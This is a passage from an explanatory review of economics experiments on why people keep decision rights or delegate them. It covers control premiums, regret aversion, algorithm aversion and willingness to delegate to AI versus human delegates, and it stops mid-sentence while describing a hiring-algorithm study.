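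Roughly 30 to 50 percent of subordinates made no effort, depending on the treatment and on whether the subordinate was an agent or a principal who had delegated. This was almost never the best choice. Agents in the last treatment expected a principal with authority to make an effort of about 69, so an effort of 5 would have brought them about 0.46 points on average and cost only 0.06. The subordinates who made no effort don't seem to have misunderstood the game, since they worked at least as hard as the others when they held authority.

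### Being overruled, and regretting it

Fehr and colleagues think principals kept authority partly because they dislike being overruled. To test this, they looked at what principals did in the round after they had delegated. Some principals whose agents took the blue card had seen the cards, and so knew that the agent had passed over the red one. They were about 20 percentage points less likely to delegate again than principals whose agents took the blue card but who hadn't seen the cards, even though the blue card paid both groups the same. These principals were no more likely to delegate again than those who had ended up with the 10-point card. Partners in the next round were chosen at random, so they weren't punishing the agent who had overruled them.

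In a further experiment, principals who delegated could no longer look for the cards or recommend one, so agents could not overrule them. Principals delegated in 67 percent of rounds, compared with 41 percent in a similar game where agents could overrule them, even though delegating was more profitable in that game. The comparison isn't perfect, since the change also spared principals from choosing how much effort to make. Principals still kept authority in a third of rounds, so they must have had reasons other than avoiding being overruled.

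Regret could explain why being overruled is unpleasant. Principals usually made less effort after delegating than when they held authority. A principal who delegated and still saw the cards could therefore infer that she would also have seen them if she had kept authority, and could have taken the red card. In an online appendix, Fehr and colleagues show mathematically that a principal who anticipates this regret may keep authority even when delegating would earn her more on average. The same regret makes a subordinate reluctant to look for the cards, because someone who sees nothing never finds out that she has been ignored. The theory would explain both why principals were reluctant to delegate and why some subordinates made no effort.

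The theory also fits participants' responses to a separate set of bets, each offering an even chance of winning 6 francs or losing an amount between 2 and 7 francs. Fehr and colleagues took refusals as a sign of regret aversion, and found that principals were 12 percent less likely to delegate for each additional bet they refused. But people may also refuse such bets because they dislike losses in general.

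The regret would also have to be strong, since an overruled principal loses only 5 points. At the average efforts in the last treatment, she would earn about 33.9 points after the cost of her effort, while a principal who kept authority and took the red card would earn about 31.5 because she worked much harder. The overruled principal would have earned more by keeping authority only if she had also kept her effort low.

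### Putting a price on the right to decide

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) tried to measure how much people value the right to decide for its own sake. This is difficult because a principal who keeps a decision may just be pessimistic about the agent, dislike risk, or care about what the agent earns. They first found the point at which a principal was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, then asked her to value the two options again without telling her where they came from.

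Their game has no hidden information. Whoever holds the decision right chooses between two versions of a project and sets an effort level, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Only that person pays for the effort. In one of the ten games, success pays 220 points to the player whose preferred version was chosen and 190 to the other. Failure pays each of them 100.

The agent secretly commits to the effort he will make if he is given the decision. Without seeing this number, the principal states the lowest effort for which she would hand the decision over. If his effort is at least as high as her minimum, he gets to decide. Otherwise she does. It is in her interest to state her true minimum, because a higher one would make her keep the decision in cases where she would rather delegate, and a lower one would make her delegate in cases where she would rather keep it. Her answer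 also doesn't depend on what she expects the agent to do.

Suppose she would make an effort of 50 herself, at a cost of 25 points, and sets a minimum of 40 for the agent. Her choices define two lotteries:

- If she keeps the decision, she has an even chance of 195 or 75 points, which is 135 on average.
- If she delegates to an agent who just meets her minimum, and who chooses the version he prefers, she has a 40 percent chance of 190 points and a 60 percent chance of 100, which is 136 on average.

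A principal who judges lotteries by their averages would find these about equally good, so this one places almost no value on deciding for herself. Now suppose she sets the minimum at 64. Delegating would then give her 157.6 points on average, but she is only just willing to do it. She therefore values 135 points with the decision right as much as 157.6 points without it. Her control premium is 22.6 points, or 16.7 percent.

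But most people don't judge lotteries only by their averages, so in the second part of the experiment, participants stated the smallest certain payment they would accept instead of each lottery their own choices had produced. They saw the lotteries in random order, with no mention of the game. Each lottery also showed what another participant would earn. Someone who dislikes risk or cares about other people's earnings should do so in both parts, so these preferences can't explain a difference between the parts. If the decision right has no value in itself, a principal should state the same amount for both lotteries in a pair.

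On average, the 69 principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7 percent higher than the lotteries they got by keeping control. About 83 percent of them priced the delegation lotteries higher, and the average premium was positive in all ten games. The size of the premium depends a good deal on how it is measured. When Bartling and colleagues compared the lotteries' average payoffs instead of their prices, it was only 7.1 percent, though that figure probably understates the premium for people who dislike risk, because keeping control usually means taking the riskier lottery.

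Five of the games were copies of the other five with every payoff and cost doubled, and the premium in points roughly doubled too. This suggests that people would also give up substantial amounts to keep authority in larger decisions. However, participants earned only about 80 dollars on average, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pattern continues when a house or a company is at stake.

The premium was also larger when the principal's and agent's interests were more closely aligned. Disagreement with the delegate mainly makes control more useful, and the method removes that part of its value. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people enjoy a decision more when it also benefits someone else, and that some people may prefer not to make a decision that could lead to an unfair outcome. The finding about aligned interests is less secure than the one about stakes, because in one of the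 two games with no conflict over the project, the difference is no longer statistically significant when average payoffs replace prices.

If the finding about alignment is right, principals give up the most when they delegate to someone who shares their goals, which is also when the insurance model most favours delegating.

Bartling and colleagues tested several other explanations. Principals might have believed they were luckier when they controlled events, but 91 percent of them would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their payoffs. They might also have punished agents who failed to meet their minimum by making less effort themselves. In that case, the premium should have been larger when the minimum was low, since failing to meet a low minimum is more insulting, but it was larger when the minimum was high.

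Dislike of being overruled can't fully explain the control premium, because principals in this game pay to keep control even though they make no recommendation that an agent could reject. Bartling and colleagues also offered participants the same kind of bets that Fehr and colleagues had used, this time to measure loss aversion, and found that refusing the bets was unrelated to the premium. Regret may therefore matter in the card game, where a principal can see exactly what she missed, without being the main reason people value the right to decide.

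### Betting on oneself

In both of these games, the person who decides also affects what someone else earns, so principals might be paying for power over another person. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) removed this possibility. Participants chose only whether their own pay would depend on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different question. The chosen answer paid 20 dollars if correct, and the choice didn't affect the partner's pay.

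Before making these choices, participants looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they or their partner would get it right. They later saw only these estimates. For example, a participant might have given herself a 50 percent chance and her partner 60 percent. Betting on herself would then have been worth 10 dollars on average and betting on her partner 12, so she would have given up an average of 2 dollars by betting on herself.

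Since the experimenters drew the questions at random, someone with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would bet on herself half the time. Participants were overconfident, so their beliefs justified betting on themselves in 56.3 percent of choices, but they did so in 59.9 percent. The working paper attributes about two thirds of the excess over half to overconfidence and one third to a preference for control. In the published version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) report a wider gap, with participants betting on themselves in 64.9 percent of choices when their beliefs justified only 56.4 percent. Both versions estimate that participants gave up an average of 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings to keep control.

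The preference mattered mostly in close decisions. When the two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves in 65.8 percent of choices, compared with the 53.8 percent expected if they had followed their estimates. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they almost always chose the better bet. Most behaved as if they had a fixed limit, betting on themselves unless the partner's advantage exceeded it. The average limit was between 3 and 6 percentage points, worth $0.62 to $1.19. Many participants had a limit of zero, and a few preferred to bet on their partner.

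Participants might also have avoided betting on their partner because they knew less about him. To test this, Owens and colleagues told some participants their partner's score on an earlier quiz and the share of previous participants who had answered his question correctly. The average limit did not fall, but the overall excess of bets on oneself almost disappeared, which Owens and colleagues attribute to a few participants who repeatedly bet on their partner when the odds favoured themselves. This group had only 26 people, so it is hard to be sure.

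The split between overconfidence and control is also uncertain, because the experiment measures beliefs with another bet. The computer draws a random percentage. If the participant's estimate of her own chance of being right is higher, her payment depends on her quiz answer. If it is lower, she gets a lottery with the drawn percentage as its chance of winning. A participant who prefers to rely on herself therefore has a reason to overstate her chance. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* finds that, with this kind of method, people report beliefs about themselves 18 percent above their true beliefs because they want control. It estimates that at least 68 percent of what researchers would usually call overconfidence is deliberate overstatement. If the same thing happened in the quiz experiment, the control premium was larger than it appeared.

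### People who pay not to choose

Averages can hide people who would rather not decide. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) looked for such people using a simpler method, online, with 1,422 participants. They first found two options that a participant liked equally, then asked what she would pay to choose between them herself.

The first option was always a lottery with a 25 percent chance of 600 points and a 75 percent chance of 1,600. The second gave equal chances of 600 points and a larger prize. Over ten choices, a computer program adjusted the larger prize until the participant seemed indifferent. Someone who cares only about average payoffs is indifferent when the prize is 2,100 points, because both lotteries then average 1,350. People who dislike risk need a larger prize. In ten further choices, participants could either choose between the two lotteries themselves,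 at a price that varied and was sometimes negative, or let an anonymous participant choose for them. Since they liked both lotteries equally, they had no financial reason to pay anything.

Nevertheless, 53.8 percent were willing to pay to choose, giving up an average of 14 percent of the lottery's expected value. Another 27.1 percent were willing to pay to have the other person choose, giving up an average of 9 percent. The remaining 19.1 percent would pay for neither. Overall, the average premium for choosing was 67 points, or 5 percent of the expected value. The median was only 12 points, less than 1 percent, so a typical person in this experiment barely cared who chose, and a minority with strong preferences accounted for most of the average.

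Two findings suggest that participants were indifferent between the lotteries and weren't paying to get the one they preferred. The results were similar among the half of participants whose earlier choices had been highly consistent, and those who ended up choosing split almost evenly between the two lotteries.

Freundt and colleagues then replaced the other person with a coin toss. The average premium fell by half, to 33 points. This suggests that people object partly to having another *person* decide for them, though we can infer little from a coin toss about how they would treat an AI, which makes choices as a person does. Some people were still willing to pay to avoid the coin toss, perhaps because they dislike chance. Those who paid to delegate may have wanted a random choice more than to avoid responsibility. Freundt and colleagues say they can't separate these motives in their experiment.

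### When the delegate clearly knows more

None of these experiments involves a delegate with real expertise. In the card game, an agent who sees the cards has bought information that the principal could have bought at the same price. In the game used by Bartling and colleagues, an agent who promises an effort of 64 is no more skilled than the principal, who could make the same effort herself. Freundt and colleagues offer two options that the participant likes equally, so a delegate can't choose better than she would. In the quiz, participants could bet on a partner because they thought his question was easier, without admitting that he knew more than they did.

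A patient who needs surgery can't do the surgeon's job by trying harder, which might make her either more or less willing to delegate than the people in these experiments. If the main obstacle to delegating is regret, she should be more willing, because she knows she couldn't have done better alone. The nearest comparison is the principals who could no longer look for the cards after delegating, and they did delegate more often. But if people value making a decision for its own sake, the surgeon's skill doesn't remove that value, although it means the patient gives up more by keeping the decision. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because they never vary how much more the delegate is able to know.

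The experiments also leave out much of the doubt that principals have about real experts. Participants in the quiz saw their own estimates of both chances, and principals in the game with a minimum effort could be certain that the agent would meet it. A patient, by contrast, has to judge a surgeon's skill without having it herself.

In the opening example, where the person gets 70 claims right and the AI gets 85, handing them all over would increase her earnings by 21 percent, more than any of the average premiums that Bartling, Owens, Freundt and their colleagues measured. If the same premiums applied, a person with an average wish for control who believed both figures would hand over the claims. Many principals in the card game gave up more than this, but they had to work out for themselves what delegating was worth. A person who keeps the claims may have an unusually strong wish to decide,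 or she may doubt that she gets only 70 right or that the AI gets 85.

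## Forecasters who abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the phenomenon its name, reports five experiments in which watching an algorithm forecast made people less willing to rely on its forecasts. Someone might watch an algorithm to check its makers' claims about its accuracy, and most participants who could compare this one with the human forecaster did see it do better. The algorithm was a simple statistical model fitted to past cases, not an AI system of the kind people use today.

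### Betting on a model or on a person

In three of the studies, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about a real former applicant, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted how successful the student had become. Success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and progress at work two years after graduation. Forecasts were percentiles, so 80 meant that the student would do better than 80 percent of classmates. The model used the same eight facts and drew on the results of hundreds of past students. In the other two studies, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by their number of departing airline passengers in 2011, using five facts such as the number of major airports.

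In four of the studies, the experimenters first randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw a series of the model's forecasts, each followed by the correct answer. A second saw a series of human forecasts with the correct answers, and in most of the studies the participants made these forecasts themselves. A third saw both the model's and the human forecasts, and a control group saw neither. In the remaining study, everyone saw both, and the experimenters varied the payment rule.

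Everyone then chose which forecaster would determine their pay. In the business-school studies, the choice covered ten new students, and each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth usually earned 1 dollar. In the airline studies, it covered a single state, and the forecast earned 1 dollar if it was perfect and 15 cents less for each rank it was off. Participants who chose the model couldn't change its answers, so they delegated the decision fully.

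| Task | Alternative to the model | Participants | Average bonus from the model | Average bonus from the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Own forecasts | 361 | $1.78 | $1.38 |
| Business students (everyone saw both) | Own forecasts | 206 | $1.77 | $1.09 |
| Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 410 | $0.48 | $0.31 |
| Airline passengers (repeat) | Own forecasts | 1,036 | $0.49 | $0.30 |
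| Business students | Another participant's forecasts | 354 | $1.79 | $1.38 |

People who bet on the human therefore earned 22 to 40 percent less than they would have by betting on the model. That loss is larger than most of the control premiums in the previous section, although people who pay a control premium know roughly how much they are giving up.

Depending on the study, people who had not seen the model's forecasts either mostly bet on it or split about evenly between the model and the human. People who had seen both forecast were less likely to bet on the model. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 40 percentage points in the first business-school study, about 23 points when the alternative was another participant, and 13 to 15 points in the airline studies.

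Across the five studies, 83 percent of participants who saw both the model and the human forecast saw the model make smaller errors on average. Even these participants were less likely to bet on the model than people who knew nothing about its performance, though in the smaller airline study the difference could have been due to chance. Seeing the human's errors had no comparable effect. Participants who had just seen their own errors did not become significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

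### How confidence changed

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the results to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She will probably shrug it off if the detour was her own idea, but if her satnav suggested it, she may hesitate to follow the satnav next time.

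Participants rated their confidence in the model and in the human on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first study, people who hadn't watched the model make forecasts rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2, compared with 2.5 to 2.6 among people who had. Watching the model significantly lowered confidence in it in all four studies that made the comparison, while watching the human significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

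Lower confidence doesn't explain the whole effect. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model's forecasts. The model was better, so this choice also cost them money.

The studies also don't compare reactions to equal errors, because the human's errors were larger. This makes people's tolerance of them more striking, but people had also expected more of the model to begin with. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The model actually got 6 right, and participants got 2. Participants who had watched the model expected it to get 15 right, and those who had seen only their own results expected to get 8 right themselves. Both expectations were roughly half the control group's, so on this measure people learned as much from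 their own mistakes as from the model's. Expectations of the model fell further only because they started higher.

Their estimates of the average error fit the original explanation better. Participants who had seen both forecasters correctly estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks, but they put the model's at 6.5 when it was really 4.4. The control group, who had seen nothing, guessed 5.1 for the model. Watching the model had left people with a less accurate idea of how good it was. However, participants gave these estimates after making their choice, so some may have been justifying it.

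### Other reasons to give up on an algorithm

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to compare the human and the model on particular skills. Participants thought the model weighed information more consistently but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, argue that this belief about learning helps cause the aversion. We expect a person who makes a mistake to do better next time, but we may conclude that an algorithm that makes one is permanently flawed.

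In one of seven experiments, participants read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged people's personality traits correctly 80 percent of the time. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the algorithm's ability to learn from mistakes at 4.5 and the psychologist's at 5.8. They also trusted the algorithm slightly less, at 4.6 compared with 5.0. In the next experiment, participants who read that the algorithm's accuracy had risen from 60 to 70 to 80 percent over its first year trusted it as much as the psychologist.

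People were also more willing to choose an algorithm when they saw evidence that it could learn. Reich and colleagues asked 300 people to choose between an algorithm's evaluation of someone's personality and a psychologist's, with a chance of a bonus for picking the accurate one. Of those who knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 27 percent chose it. The share was 51 percent among those who read that it was right 80 percent of the time, and 66 percent among those who read that it had improved to 80 percent. In another experiment, participants could estimate the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to a machine. When the researchers called the machine an "algorithm" in the instructions, 44 percent left the estimate to it, compared with 67 percent when they called it a "machine learning algorithm".

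An algorithm that has improved from 60 to 80 percent in a year may well pass 80 percent in the next, so participants who chose it might simply have expected better answers. The belief that people learn was also a poor reason for participants in the forecasting studies to choose their own forecasts, because Dietvorst and colleagues gave no feedback during the paid forecasts, so participants could not learn from their mistakes.

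The middle figure of 51 percent fits poorly with the simple claim that errors put people off. Participants learned from the 80 percent record that the algorithm got one case in five wrong, yet this record nearly doubled the algorithm's share. Perhaps they had expected an algorithm to be much worse at judging personality, whereas the control group in the airline study expected the model to perform far better than it did. If so, the effect of seeing an algorithm's errors depends on whether it performs better or worse than people expected.

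People may also care more about getting an answer almost exactly right than about avoiding large errors. Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti tested this in nine studies with 4,820 participants, reported in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020). They found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the gap between a perfect forecast and one off by 2 seems larger to people than the gap between forecasts off by 10 and 12.

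This can favour a worse forecaster. Suppose we score how bad a forecast feels as the square root of its error. A model that is always off by 4 then scores 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half has a larger average error, 4.5, but an average score of only 1.5, so someone with these feelings would choose the person. The principal in the insurance example, whose loss is the square of the error, would strongly prefer the model.

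In one experiment, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst and Bharti worked, participants paid more to switch to a forecasting model with a better chance of perfection, although its average performance and expected earnings were the same as the others'. In another part of the research, Dietvorst and Bharti made the task harder to predict. The algorithm still followed the best possible strategy but was less likely to give a perfect answer, as any forecaster would be. Participants became more likely to use their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. Improving an algorithm may therefore do little to persuade people to use it in fields such as investing, where even the best possible forecasts often miss.

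The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.92 with the true airline rankings, but only 0.53 with the business students' success. This difference could help explain why the original effect was so much larger for forecasts about students than for forecasts about airline passengers. The comparison is only suggestive, because one group of participants came to a university laboratory and the other took part online.

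A preference for near-perfect answers can't fully explain what Dietvorst and colleagues observed in 2015. In the larger airline study, every group thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect prediction. Among participants who individually believed this, 63 percent of those who hadn't seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. People who wanted only the best chance of a perfect answer would have bet on the model whether or not they had seen it perform.

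### Mistakes that anyone can spot

The explanations so far treat all errors of the same size alike. In 2026, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman presented *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* at IMEBESS, a conference on experimental social science. They distinguished errors by how obvious they are, calling a mistake blatant if even people with limited expertise confidently recognise it as one. In their four experiments, blatant mistakes put participants off more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot, both with a predictive model in an estimation task and with a language model in a reasoning task.

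In both tasks, participants avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same one. Müller-Trede and colleagues then ran a direct replication of an influential earlier study and again found algorithm aversion. Their results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to it.

Participants in the 2015 studies forgave the human and not the model, which is puzzling if people treat algorithms and human advisers so similarly. One reason may be that the human in most of those studies was the participant herself. Her own forecast seems reasonable when she makes it, so her errors can look like bad luck, while a model's forecast that is far from her own may look absurd immediately. The results partly fit this idea, because watching the human significantly lowered confidence in the human only in the study where the human was someone else. But even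 in that study, watching the model made participants less likely to bet on it, while watching the person did not make them significantly less likely to bet on the person. Obvious mistakes could explain this difference only if the model made more of them than the person did.

When an AI system's mistakes are obvious, users could correct them instead of refusing to use the system. Errors that look plausible do more damage because users would miss them. An obvious mistake may still be a good reason to distrust the system if it suggests that the system also makes mistakes users can't see.

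### Permission to adjust the forecasts

In the original studies, participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested what happens when people can change the forecasts a little. Their participants predicted the percentiles of 20 high-school students on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. Every participant learned beforehand that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

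When participants could not change the model's forecasts, only 32 percent chose to use them. The share was 76 percent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust:

| Largest permitted change | Share choosing the model | Average change made |
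|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Participants were almost as likely to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10. Dietvorst and colleagues had expected people to value adjustment as a way to correct the model's errors, but 2 percentiles is too small a change for that. Even if a participant moved every forecast in the right direction, her average error would fall only from 17.5 to 15.5, which would earn her nothing extra under the payment rule. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care little about how much.

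This desire isn't specific to algorithms. In a supplementary study, participants were also more willing to use another non-expert's forecasts if they could modify them. Principals showed a similar wish for control when the delegate was human, but here a token share of the decision satisfied many people. Being able to adjust made much less difference in Sele and Chugunova's experiment. Their participants couldn't rely entirely on themselves, so those who wanted to keep control had less reason to reject the algorithm in the first place.

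People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts and earned more, because more of them used it. Their adjustments did not need to be good for this to happen. A small limit also restricts the damage that bad adjustments can do. In the first experiment, people who saw the model's forecasts and could change them as much as they liked changed them by 8.2 percentiles on average, while those who chose the model under the 10-percentile limit changed them by 4.7.

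Dietvorst and colleagues ran a third experiment to test whether the benefit of letting people adjust an algorithm lasts after they learn how well they did. Participants used the model for ten forecasts, which some could adjust and others could not, and then learned how they had performed. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, rated the model more highly relative to themselves, and were more likely to choose an algorithm for the next ten. People who could adjust the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as people who had no limit, and made better forecasts in the second round.

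A company could therefore get more of its staff to use a good model by letting them change its answers slightly. The evidence supports this for forecasts on a scale, where a small change, such as 2 percentiles, does little harm. Staff can't slightly change a decision to approve or refuse a loan, because they can only accept or reverse it.

### Why other experiments found the opposite

Logg and colleagues found that people relied more on advice they were told came from an algorithm, even in matters of taste. Participants who forecast the chart positions of pop songs moved their estimates 37 percent of the way toward advice labelled as an algorithm's, and 21 percent toward the same advice labelled as other people's. For predictions of whether one person would find another attractive, the figures were 38 and 26 percent. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results on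 attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

Several differences between the experiments on aversion and appreciation together explain most of the conflict between their results. One is whether participants had seen the algorithm err. Participants in the advice experiments had no record of its performance, and neither did the control groups in the 2015 studies, who were also fairly willing to use the model. Logg and colleagues repeated the control condition of the airline study with 403 new participants, and 66 percent of those who could choose between their own estimate and the model's chose the model. This is close to the original result for participants who had not seen the model err.

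Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent chose the model, 22 percentage points more than when it was their own estimate. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference reflects people's attachment to their own judgement and not their view of algorithms. Another participant is also a weak alternative. In the experiment by Reich and colleagues in which only 27 percent chose the algorithm, the alternative was a psychologist judging personality, which people expect psychologists to do well.

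People can give an algorithm's advice more weight without handing over the decision. In the song and attraction forecasts, participants stayed closer on average to their own first answer than to the algorithm's. If forced to choose one, they might well have kept their own. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 people. Participants would have been most accurate if they had adopted the estimate outright, but they moved only about a third of the way toward it.

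The same person can therefore prefer algorithms to other people, prefer her own judgment to both, and lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it err. Dietvorst and colleagues set out to demonstrate only the last of these tendencies. It matters more in fields where errors come to light daily than in fields where nobody learns for years whether a forecast was right.

Experience in the field may also make people less willing to take advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often at work. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the public, who had used it.

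### Convention and importance

People may distrust algorithms partly because they are new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this in two studies with 1,199 participants. In one, participants read about a fictional college that tested how it selected students. Either an admissions officer or an algorithm looked for 30 weak students among 100 former applicants and missed 16. Participants also read that one of the two methods was conventional, meaning that colleges had relied on it for the past ten years and most still used it.

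The officer and the algorithm made exactly the same errors in this study, so it compares reactions to them more cleanly than the forecasting studies do. Participants rated how serious the errors were and how concerned they felt on scales from 1 to 6. When officers were the conventional choice, the average rating was 5.0 for the algorithm's errors and 4.2 for the officer's. When algorithms were the conventional choice, the ratings were 4.9 and 4.6. The gap shrank by more than half, mostly because participants judged the officer more harshly.

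The framing affected recommendations for the future more strongly. When algorithms were the convention, participants were even biased against human decision-makers who had erred. Participants were judging a fictional case with no money at stake, but their answers suggest that aversion to algorithms could weaken as their use becomes normal, and that people who work alongside an established AI may have their own mistakes judged more severely.

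Aversion to algorithms may, however, grow with the importance of the decision. *When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were less willing to use an algorithm for a particularly important decision, even though they could recognise that it performed better than a human expert. Reich and colleagues found no effect of stakes, but the stakes in their study were minor: some participants had a chance of receiving a poster of the artwork they were choosing. If aversion does grow with importance, it is most common where it does the most harm, because an error rate 5 percentage points higher than necessary matters far more in diagnosing a serious illness than in choosing a film.

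Language models now sometimes decide whether to rely on a person or on another program, so Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) gave them a version of the same bet in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. Each model saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and had to bet 100 dollars on one of the two forecasters. One had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The eight models tested in 2024 favoured the algorithm overall, although they gave human experts higher ratings when asked directly whom they trusted. When the human had the better record, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm about 68 percent of the time. Six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families, tested in January 2026, usually picked the better forecaster, and their remaining lean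 toward the algorithm could have been due to chance.

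## The same people offered a human delegate and an AI delegate

Most participants in the forecasting studies who rejected the model made the forecasts themselves, so they may have objected to the model or just wanted to decide. An experimenter can learn more by offering the same person both a human and an AI delegate.

For *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants' choices affected their pay. In both, they measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the delegates performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

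On average, then, these participants did not show algorithm aversion. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that apparent algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to decide for oneself. If so, companies that want their staff to use an AI should address worries about losing control as well as try to build trust in the system.

In their comparison, Logg and colleagues gave separate groups different alternatives to the model, and nobody had to choose between her own estimate and another person's. When the same people are asked about both a human and an AI delegate, they are reluctant to delegate to the human too.

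### What refusing both delegates shows

The experiments give good evidence that people don't reject AI simply because it isn't human. It is harder to show that a wish for control explains why they reject it. Suppose a participant is right 70 percent of the time. She would hand over to an AI that is right at least 78 percent of the time, and to a person who is right at least 82 percent of the time. She therefore demands 8 extra points of accuracy from the AI and 12 from the person. (These figures are invented.)

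She might want 8 points to give up control to anyone, and 4 more if the delegate is a person, because she dislikes depending on a stranger. Or she might not care about control at all, and want 8 points to accept the AI because she distrusts machines and 12 to accept the person because she distrusts strangers. Her answers would be the same either way, so comparing them shows only that her objections to the person are 4 points stronger than her objections to the AI. It doesn't show how much the two sets of objections have in common.

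A common cause is still the simpler explanation, and it would be more convincing if the same participants refused both the AI and the human. But the common cause needn't be that participants value control for its own sake. An overconfident participant would refuse both delegates because she thinks she can do better than either. Someone who doubts that past performance will carry over to her own task would also refuse both.

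Asking people about both delegates may also change their answers. A participant who has just declined to delegate to a human may feel she should decline the AI too, to be consistent. She may also compare the delegates' records more carefully than she would examine one alone. An employee whose company installs an AI system usually has no human delegate with a published record to compare it with.

The earlier experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, which varied the pay for ceding control to an algorithm, suggests that beliefs about performance matter too. Only some participants were told how well the algorithm performed. To illustrate how varying the pay works, suppose a participant answers 70 percent of questions correctly, the algorithm answers 85 percent correctly, and she earns 1 dollar for each correct answer she gives herself. She averages 70 cents per question on her own, so she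 should accept the algorithm if each of its correct answers pays her at least 82 cents, because 0.85 × 82 cents is about 70 cents. If she insists on 95 cents, she rejects offers worth up to almost 81 cents per question and earns 70 cents instead.

Telling participants how well the algorithm performed made them more willing to rely on it when doing so paid less per correct answer than trusting their own assessment. People would need good reason to think the algorithm would get more answers right before accepting lower pay for each one. Participants still under-used the algorithm, so the information only partly overcame their reluctance.

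### Why people might prefer to rely on an AI

Participants in the 2025 experiments were more reluctant to delegate to the human than to the AI. A wish to decide for themselves can't explain the difference, because they gave up the decision either way. In *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) attribute the preference for AI to the social risk of relying on another person.

Earlier laboratory experiments had found that people treat a risk differently when it depends on someone else's choice. For example, someone might accept a gamble with a 40 percent chance of winning if a machine settles it at random, but want a 50 percent chance if a stranger's choice settles it. Neither the money nor the odds can explain this difference, so economists have attributed it to betrayal aversion, which means that people find it worse to lose because another person let them down than to lose through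 bad luck.

This could explain why people prefer an AI even when it is no more accurate than the human. A principal who loses money because an AI got a forecast wrong may not feel that anyone has wronged her. The results of Freundt and colleagues fit this idea, since people in their experiment would pay half as much to choose for themselves when the alternative was a coin toss as when it was another person's choice.

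However, an AI resembles a coin only in some ways. A company designs it, and the company's interests may differ from the user's. If people think of an AI as acting for the company that sells it, they may feel betrayed by its mistakes too, and prefer it less. An AI that talks like a person might also lose some of its advantage. Social risk depends on what people think the delegate is, so a finding about forecasting software may not apply to a conversational agent.

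Social risk should also matter less when the human delegate can't betray the principal, as when he has already recorded his answers without knowing that anyone would rely on them. He might still be wrong. If people still preferred the AI to such a delegate, they would need some other reason, such as a belief that machines are more consistent.

### Hiring managers who learned their own score

An experiment on hiring partly separates overconfidence from other reasons for refusing an algorithm. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, recruited 744 people online to act as workers and 754 to act as managers. The workers found the missing piece in visual patterns and counted zeros in a grid, then did a "job task" that mixed the two tasks.

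Each manager studied the results of 20 workers and then made 20 hiring decisions. For each, she saw two workers' genders and their scores on the first two tasks, and tried to pick the worker who had done better on the job task. She earned 2 pounds if she was right about one randomly chosen pair. Finally, she decided whether her pay should depend on an algorithm's choices instead of her own.

The algorithm was a simple formula, which Dargnies and colleagues fitted to the results of at least 200 workers:

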